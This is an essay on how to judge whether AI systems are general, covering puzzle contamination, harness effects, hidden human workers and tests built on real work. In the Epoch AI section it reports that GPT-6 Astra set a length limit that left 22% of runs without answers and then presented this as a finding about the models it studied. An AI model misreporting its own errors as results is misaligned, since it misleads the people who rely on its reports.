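Public puzzles may already be in the training data, so Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new ones, called P-ARC. No model passed all five parts on more than 8% of them. Contamination could explain some of the drop in scores from the older tasks, but the new puzzles were probably also harder. They rated the new puzzles between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, and kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning settings. A clean test for contamination would need old and new puzzles that people find equally hard. P-ARC also won't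 stay useful for long, because it is now public and developers can train later models on it.

### A second test of the same ability

A model that has become better at learning unfamiliar games should also improve on games from a different designer. Researchers could check this with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. The company could have trained it on similar games, but has not explained the gain.

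The other test is a set of puzzles from *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and after a failed attempt the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. The test has 17 private games with 20 levels each. Its main score covers the first five levels of each game, where players learn the rules, and uses almost the same formula as ARC-AGI-3. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra, with the ARC-AGI-3 score that ARC Prize measured using its standard harness.

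| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 score | 1.5 | 30.2 | 62.7 |
| Witness score, first five levels | 22.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Witness score, all 20 levels | 1.8 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Witness levels solved, out of 1,700 | 203 | 405 | 389 |

Opus 5 gained about 29 points on ARC-AGI-3 but only 8 on the main Witness score. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but slightly lower on Witness. One would expect this pattern if some of the ARC-AGI-3 progress came from practising similar games.

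The other rows suggest a broader improvement. Opus 5 solved twice as many Witness levels as Opus 4.8, and its score over all 20 levels was five times as high. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, Witness describes the board in text, so the model doesn't have to interpret a picture. When Ning and colleagues gave models the raw grid instead, several did much worse, but Opus 5 was largely unaffected. Opus 5 may therefore have improved partly at reading grids, which would help it more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness.

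Individual games are harder to interpret. In early tests that The Decoder describes, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move. It hadn't yet had a chance to experiment, so it probably recognised the type of puzzle. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the same genre. Greg Kamradt, who worked on ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

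On the public Witness games, telling Opus 5 the rules raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8. It could plan and draw the paths almost perfectly once it knew the rules, so it had lost most of its points by failing to discover them. Both tests are meant to measure the ability to discover rules. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1 with the same help, so it must have had trouble using the rules as well.

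### When training for a test builds general ability

Students also train for tests by working through past papers, and nobody concludes from a good mark that they know only the answers to those papers.

A student's mark is informative partly because people can't practise on the same scale as machines. A person working without a break would need 31 years to get through NVARC's 3.26 million training samples at five minutes each. Students usually find it easier to learn the subject than to prepare for every question that might come up. A developer with enough computing power can train a system to cover those questions instead, and the score alone won't show whether the system learned the subject.

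But training for a test can also make a machine more general. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 public games, rewarding it for results, and then tested it on private games whose rules were not in the training set. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, which is still very low. It also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of discovery (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). These outside gains matter more, because practice at drawing paths on a grid would not be enough to explain them. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve under the same training.

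The variety of the training games may have made the difference. Each game had its own rules, so memorising the rules of one would have been little help with the next, but trying something, looking at what went wrong and revising the guess would have helped with all of them. Training for a test is more likely to build general capability if the same method works across the practice tasks, most of the answers differ, and the model is capable enough to learn that method.

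Ning expects something similar to happen with interactive games as developers train for more varied and unusual ones. He compares it to programming, where models first mastered small fixed tests such as HumanEval, then competitions with new problems, and now work as coding agents. Developers targeted each test, but preparing for many different tests in succession produced systems that were useful well beyond them.

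An outside observer can check for this by comparing a model with its predecessor on the test its developers were probably aiming at and on several they probably weren't. Substantial gains on all of them suggest a broader ability, although gains on different tests can't be compared point for point. The comparison works only if the other tests stay unfamiliar. Ning and colleagues keep Witness's 17 test games private and can generate replacements, but the training games are public, so a developer could use them to prepare for Witness too.

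## What counts as one system

An office agent's answer may come from a model, the harness around it, several other programs and sometimes a person. The same outputs can look like the work of a general system or a narrow one, depending on which of these the observer counts as part of the system.

### Metaculus's "unified" system

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two long-running questions about when someone will announce a general AI system. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for a general one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* recorded a median of April 2033 for the general system as recently as February.

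Each question defines its system by a short list of tasks. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives four for the general system:

- pass a two-hour conversation test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average
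- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

By February 2026, the version on Metaculus no longer had the 75% minimum, which makes it easier for an uneven system to qualify.

A company could build a separate program for each task and put them behind one interface. To rule this out, the question requires a "single unified software system", not one "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". Its suggested check is whether the system can explain its own work, for instance by giving its reasoning on an exam question or naming the parts of the car as it assembles them.

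Colbourn (2026) and a commenter called fergusq debated this clause in January 2026, in the comments under *AI Risk timelines*, a post by Colbourn that relied on such forecasts. Colbourn argued that any unified system able to do such different tasks would implicitly be general enough to do many others. fergusq replied that the clause does not specify how the system must be trained. A developer could train GPT-5 further on the tasks in the "weakly general" question, which include school maths problems and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would then do every task with the same parameters, without a separate sub-system, and could still talk about what it was doing, but it might be no better at anything else. Colbourn accepted the point, though he noted that nobody seemed to have done this.

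The explanation check is also weak because a cobbled-together system could pass it if its makers added a language model to describe the other programs' logs in fluent English, perhaps accurately. The two-hour conversation is a better safeguard because the judges can ask about anything, and fergusq agreed that it is not a narrow task.

Forecasters may also disagree about what the clause rules out. If some would accept the specially trained GPT-5 and others would not, the median combines answers to two different questions.

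### Many services instead of one system

A collection of narrow systems might itself be general. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a limited job, such as translating text or designing a machine part, and together can do any task people want done. Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. A gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet.

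The software needs a way to send each task to the right service. One method Drexler discusses is to describe every task and every service with a list of numbers, called a vector, and choose the service whose vector points in the direction closest to the task's. The usual measure of closeness is

cos θ = (t · s) / (|t| |s|),

where t is the task's vector and s is the service's. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the first number stands for paperwork and the second for languages, and a German customs form has the vector (0.9, 0.4). Its closeness to an invoice service at (1, 0) is 0.91, and its closeness to a translation service at (0, 1) is 0.41, so the invoice service gets the job. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, which computers learn from data.

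The gaps matter most for generality. Drexler proposes filling them with services that create other services. When a request falls into a gap, an automated process trains a new specialist to handle it, which takes data, computing and time on first use. For tasks that this process can't handle, slower and more expensive AI research systems would look for new methods. He concludes that a collection that can keep extending itself is general AI. In his slides for the Beneficial AGI Workshop in January 2019, he said that the "C" for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI.

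Drexler also observes that single models split work among specialised parts. In one translation system from 2017, a component learned to send fragments of sentences to different small networks, chosen from thousands. Such a system can look unified from outside, and the Metaculus clause leaves unclear how much internal division would disqualify it.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that separate services could compete with a unified system. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how several services would share that work. He also argued that combining services to do a new task would require a broad understanding of the world, in which case whatever combines them is already fairly general. If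 many services need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to merge them into one system that learns new tasks quickly.

Whether a collection of services counts as one system makes little difference to a forecast about existing jobs. An employer who can hand a hundred tasks to a hundred good services will save about as much labour as one who hands them all to a single model. But when a new kind of task arises, a forecaster should treat the collection as general if it builds the missing service itself, and as narrow automation if engineers have to build it, regardless of how many programs are involved.

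### Two harnesses for the same model

Harnesses raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because engineers can put their own knowledge of a task into them. An extreme case is a harness that the ARC Prize Foundation released for ARC-AGI-3, its test of learning unfamiliar games. The harness scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made, so it would score nothing on a new game.

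The foundation also hired researchers to build more general harnesses. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they worked with three of the public games, and the foundation then tried their harnesses on all 25. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without that harness.

The foundation takes these results as evidence that hand-built harnesses help on games their builders have seen but not on unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games it says the researchers worked with, so the Duke harness seems to have transferred very well to one unfamiliar game and not at all to another. The 97.1% is still a poor guide to how the harness would do on the next game, but this is a less serious failure than working only on games its builders knew.

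OpenAI found that more ordinary settings had a large effect. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the foundation's official test. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders attribute much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

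The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products were turned on, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. One setting keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it.

The 13.3% and 38.3% scores both come from the 25 public games, whereas the official 7.8% comes from private games, which are harder. The 38.3% should therefore be compared with the 13.3%, a nearly threefold rise, rather than with the 7.8%, which would make the rise look fivefold. The 38.3% also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, because Opus 5's 30.2%, which The Decoder reported beside it, was an official score.

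The foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra give a cleaner comparison because they used the same private games for both harnesses. The headline scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. But Astra ran at maximum reasoning effort with the standard harness and at a lower setting with the provider's. ARC Prize also published results at matching effort settings.

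| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same effort, switching from the standard harness to the provider's added between 36 and 60 points. More effort helped a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the provider's. One plausible reason is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work things out again at every move, so extra thinking partly makes up for the loss. The costs fit this explanation, since the medium-effort runs cost about $48,000 with the standard harness and about $19,000 with the provider's.

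An employer who plans to use Astra with the provider's harness should go by the right-hand column. The left-hand column shows how much Astra depends on keeping its reasoning.

### Chollet's rule

A test needs a rule for separating harnesses that contain the answers from those that only let a model remember its own thoughts. The foundation's first policy was to use no special harness for official scores. After OpenAI published its results, Chollet drew a finer distinction, The Decoder reported. He excludes any harness that was made to solve the test or that contains knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use.

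The rule allows retained reasoning and compaction, because OpenAI built them for long conversations and coding work. It excludes replaying human moves. It also excludes a harness that contains advice such as "try each key once and see what moves", even if the advice would help with every game. The foundation calls this *domain-specific overfitting*, because the harness is fitted to the type of test rather than to particular items. Keeping the items private therefore doesn't reveal the overfitting.

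Some designs mix general and specific parts. Faisal describes the Duck, a prize-winning competition entry from Tufa Labs that resembles the Duke harness. In the Duck, a small language model plays each ARC game by writing and running Python programs. Running Python is useful for almost any office task, so that part would pass if every customer had it. But the Duck also converts the game's state into a form Python can use, and that part exists only for the test.

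One drawback of the rule is that different companies' models are now tested with different settings. Chollet accepts this as long as the foundation clearly reports the settings and the expense. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result separately, on the grounds that they measure different things.

The line will also move over time. The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the companies' products. Its example is prompting a model to reason step by step, which began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. An observer who always tests "the model alone" will therefore test a different set of parts each year.

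### How much harnesses matter on other tests

Harness effects vary widely between tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some large ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software work, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On a smaller software test, other researchers found that changing the harness changed one model's score by nearly 48 points. Researchers often present a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance in a model.

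Small tests can exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four harnesses on customer-service tasks, and one model's success rate ranged from 40% to 67% across the harnesses. Each combination had only 15 tasks, so the gap was four tasks. When the researchers reran another model with nothing changed, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the four-task gap.

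A much bigger experiment found little effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models with three harnesses on 642 software tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses only 0.3%. Such shares look tiny because success on a single task is all or nothing. If about half of all attempts succeed, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the shares correspond to typical differences of

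√(0.25 × 0.027) ≈ 8 points between models and √(0.25 × 0.003) ≈ 3 points between harnesses.

The harness still affected how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) a model used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 1.3 million with another. One model was an exception to the general result, scoring 6 to 8 points lower with one harness than with the other two.

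The harness may matter less for software because the agent's work is saved in files. An agent that has lost track of its reasoning can reread the files it changed, but an agent playing an ARC game can't look up what it concluded earlier about the game's objects. All three harnesses in the experiment were also general coding tools, so none contained a strategy for particular tasks.

The model that scores best can change with the harness, and an average can hide this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across harnesses, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. The paper recommends testing with several harnesses for claims about a model, and treating the harness as part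 of the system for claims about a product.

### People behind the machine

Some apparently automatic systems have had people inside them, in one case literally. The Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that Wolfgang von Kempelen built around 1770, toured for decades with a human player hidden in its cabinet. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe noted that the exhibitor's assistant, a man named Schlumberger, was never in sight during a game, and that the shows had stopped while he was ill. (Poe also argued that a real machine would win every game, which was a much worse reason.)

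Remote control makes the same trick easier with robots. In January 2024, Tesla released a video of its humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers spotted a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. That October, several of the robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event. When one guest asked, the voice from the robot replied that a human was assisting it.

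For online services, the evidence has tended to come from company records and insiders. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. The Information had reported on the manual work in 2022. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate.

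Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In late 2023, Bloomberg reported that the company had disclosed in regulatory filings that it used off-site workers, who helped with more than 70% of orders.

The role of human workers in a system is sometimes disputed. In 2024, The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in Amazon's checkout-free shops had needed human review in 2022. Amazon called the figure inaccurate and said that its reviewers mostly labelled video to improve the system, and checked only a small minority of purchases. A reviewer who corrects a customer's bill is doing part of the system's job, whereas labelling video for future training has no effect on that bill.

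A correctly placed order looks the same whether software or a hidden worker placed it, so an outsider without records has to look at timing. Suppose 50 hidden workers take five minutes over each order. Together they can handle 600 an hour. If 1,800 orders arrive within an hour, 1,200 will still be waiting at the end of it, and the last customer will wait about two hours more. Software can also slow down under a heavy load, but its owner can often rent more computers within minutes. Delays that grow at night, on public holidays or only on difficult requests may also point to hidden workers. If a robot stops working when its internet connection is cut, that doesn't prove a person was controlling it, because the robot's own model may run on a distant computer.

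### Where to draw the boundary

A workable rule is to count as part of the system only what stays unchanged when the task changes. The observer should record anything people add or alter for the new task as outside help the system needed.

| Component | What happens when the task changes | Part of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | They stay the same | Yes |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | They stay the same | Yes |
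| An automatic process that builds new services | It stays the same and builds what is missing | Yes, with its time and cost |
| A converter for ARC games | It works for other ARC games but not for invoices | Only in a claim about ARC games |
| Recorded human moves | Someone has to record new ones | No |
| A supplier's template for one customer's invoices | Someone has to write another | No |

The entry for the converter shows that what counts as part of the system depends on the claim. The more kinds of task a claim covers, the fewer components stay the same across all of them. The claim that a system can learn ARC games may be true of a model with its converter, but a claim that it can learn office work has to be true of the model without the converter.

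Notes that a system writes for itself don't count as outside help, even though they differ from task to task, because the parts of the system that stay the same produced them. For example, an office agent might work out how a new supplier lays out its invoices and save a reminder. The same reminder would count as outside help if an engineer wrote it.

The tester should also fix the system before choosing the tasks, recording the versions of the model and harness, and should include some tasks that the supplier has never seen. Otherwise, a bundle of a hundred specialised programs would pass if the tester chose from its own hundred tasks, because the bundle stays unchanged across them. The specially trained GPT-5 that fergusq imagined would also fail the new tasks, even though its parameters would stay the same.

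People need separate treatment because they also satisfy the rule. The contractor who places an order today could check an invoice tomorrow without re-engineering, so a company with hidden staff is a general system, but it isn't evidence of general AI. For a claim about AI, the tester should count every job passed to a person as a machine failure. Suppose a service completes 70% of its jobs correctly without human help and sends the rest to staff, who get 95% of those right. Customers see a success rate of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 98.5%, but the machine's own rate is 70%.

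## Tests on samples of real work

A tester can also use tasks that clients and employers already pay for. They collect assignments from many occupations and give them all to one system, without changing the model or harness between tasks. Each assignment includes a brief in ordinary language and any files the client supplied. Someone then judges whether a client would accept the finished product.

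A specialised tool does badly on a sample of real work because its one skill covers few of the assignments. A logo generator might make excellent logos, but if only 5 of 100 assignments are for logos, it can't score more than 5%. A weak general system might also score 5%, so the tester has to look at which kinds of assignment each system completed, as well as how many.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this kind, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The public set has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation.

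Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of tasks on which they rate the model's work as good or better. Each of two equally skilled people would match or beat the other at least half the time, so a score a little above 50% is roughly professional level.

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first results, at 47.6%. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude matched or outdid people on much of the work of government grants managers, software developers and editors. These jobs have little in common, so success at all three is better evidence of breadth than the 47.6% score.

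OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gain is evidence of progress in those fields, but an outsider can learn less about breadth from it than from results for 44 occupations.

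Expert judgement is also noisy. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that GDPval's human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Two graders would agree that often if each independently erred on 17.6% of verdicts (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). With one such grader per task, a model with a true score of 80% would get about 69%, and one with a true score of 20% would get about 31%. Using several graders per task reduces this distortion.

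### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI models on freelance jobs, run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. The test has 240 paid jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, which took people an average of 29 hours each, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026).

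The jobs vary widely. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. A third supplied a scanned plan and photographs of a home, and wanted a floor plan with measurements, plus pictures of the redesigned bathroom.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each job with the work the client paid for. The *automation rate* is the share of jobs on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the conditions for the July 2026 round. Each model had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per job and a budget of $50, or $150 for the most expensive model. A second agent criticised the model's work, and the model revised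 it. This setup was the same for every kind of job, so it counts as part of the system.

The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% on 10 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking. The first figure is six jobs out of 240, which a specialist tool could have matched by doing one kind of work well. The latest is 99 jobs. The sampling error on that figure is about 6 points either way, much less than Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5.

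The successes are also spread over different kinds of work. Scale AI lists the strongest areas as sound editing, images such as logos, written reports, and finding and organising data. Models do worst on jobs where many files must be consistent with each other, such as building plans or a 3D model of a house. They also often fail at programming jobs.

Human evaluators are expensive, so the researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. But it accepted far too much work from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. In the bathroom job, for example, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center for AI Safety points out that AI judges, like the AI workers they grade, are weak at operating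 3D software.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. To set the human baseline, METR usually pays skilled professionals to try each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

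The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the H and k that best fit the agent's successes and failures.

GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If k were 1, it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person a quarter as long, about 34 minutes, which would be its 80% horizon. It would succeed on 20% of tasks that take a person four times as long, about nine hours. All these times are how long a person takes. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete.

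A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so something besides length must decide many of the outcomes.

Repeating a short task doesn't lengthen the time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault.

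The longest time horizon had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

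Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that took 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

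By 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that estimates for recent models had also become more sensitive to the method, and that one correction lowered them by up to 20%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America, they added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models continued to improve exponentially at some abilities, but they were weaker at judgement than at coding.

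A horizon measures how far an ability extends within one kind of work, so it is weak evidence of breadth. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on jobs that took people longer, so the curve doesn't fit at all. A musician can transcribe a tune quickly, but the models tested in July could not. In minutes, they did finish some artwork that would take a person hours.

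### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, which gives it an unusually clear standard for judging the results. *How close is AI to taking my job* tested AI agents on three tasks that a researcher picked from work people had done there, and the agents failed all three. By October 2026 the test had grown to 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch AI had given them to six models.

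In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders score AI models' work against the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person would still have had to fix or reject every piece of work. In one experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was studying.

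In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

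The lack of any full success is partly due to how Epoch AI maintains the test. It removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The removed tasks therefore also count as evidence of what the models can do.

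### Why the results differ so much

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points apart on samples of Epoch AI's real work, yet they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Most benchmarks state the problem fully and have answers that a program can check. An employee also has to work out what the reader needs and which result matters. The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. This is one person's reading of users' reactions, but it fits the 17-point gap.

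A combined score can also hide differences in models' strengths. Lee compared an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but lower in software engineering, 164 to 167.

However, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test based on professional projects. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) explains that experts supply projects they have already completed and that a program grades the results. A program can check only requirements that someone has written down precisely, while Epoch AI's graders can also mark down a cluttered chart. The 17-point gap is also uncertain because it is an average over only 11 tasks. If the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average would have a standard error of 25/√11,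 or about 7.5 points.

The scoring rule also makes a large difference, because small failure rates add up over the parts of a job, as they did in PotARCin. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a job's 20 requirements would average 95% if scored by requirements met, but only 36% if scored by jobs completed without a fault. The tests in this table use different scoring rules, so their percentages are not comparable.

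| Test | Source of the tasks | Who or what grades them | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Experts, by blind comparison | Share of products as good as a professional's |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance jobs | Human evaluators | Share of jobs as good as the freelancer's |
| METR's time horizons | Mostly software and research tasks | Mostly programs | Human time at which half the attempts succeed |
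| Epoch AI's test | Its own staff's work | People, by hand | Average share of an employee's requirements met |

### What the samples leave out

All four tests consist of work on a computer. The Remote Labor Index also omits conversations with the client and projects that last for months, so a rate of 41.3% doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The index supports claims only about freelance jobs with a written brief and a file to deliver.

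The briefs are also clearer than many real requests. GDPval puts every necessary detail in the prompt, as Mertens and colleagues did in their study of text-based tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, so they would probably do worse if they had to find that context themselves, as office workers often do.

Results from a newer test, GDPx, suggest that this matters a great deal. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 206 tasks, which the research firm SemiAnalysis commissioned from 14 specialist companies. In one task, the model has to find the facts about a company takeover in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO reported that when the test came out in November, the best model passed only 12% of the work and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead.

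GDPx is a poor sample of the economy because its designers chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most. The low scores show that current models have trouble with long, difficult assignments in those fields. They are weaker evidence about ordinary office work, much of which is shorter and easier.

METR's tests over-represent software, partly because programs can check it automatically. Automatic checking affects training too. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* draws a comparison with training robots in simulation, which works for walking on a floor but not for hammering a nail, because the forces on a hammer are hard to simulate accurately. It argues that office work has a similar gap between simulation and reality. If so, rapid progress in programming may not carry over to work that depends on how other people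 react.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's chart had already put Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, at a 50% success rate on tasks of about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

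Part of this gap comes from the human baseline. METR times people who are new to the project, and says that someone who already knew it would be faster. A task that METR lists at five hours might take an OpenAI employee two. Naam is still right that real work is messier. METR found that agents did worse on messy tasks, and also when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

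### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a test in which a judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance, so developers have no published set of tasks to tune their models to. The test-taker, either an AI system or a skilled person, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. In Ng's example, the test-taker trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls and receives feedback while working. A system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

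In Ng's test, as in Turing's game, the judge can choose any subject, but the system does not have to pass for human. Ng notes that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's game, fooled judges partly by imitating typing errors, which would not help a call-centre operator. Unlike a set of finished briefs, the training period also tests whether the system can learn a job.

One job is too few to establish generality, because the judge might choose a job that the supplier had prepared for. Suppose a supplier has built specialised programs for 30% of the jobs that judges are likely to choose. It would pass one judge's test 30% of the time. If five judges chose independently, the chance that they would all pick prepared jobs is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, whereas a general system should do well on all five jobs.

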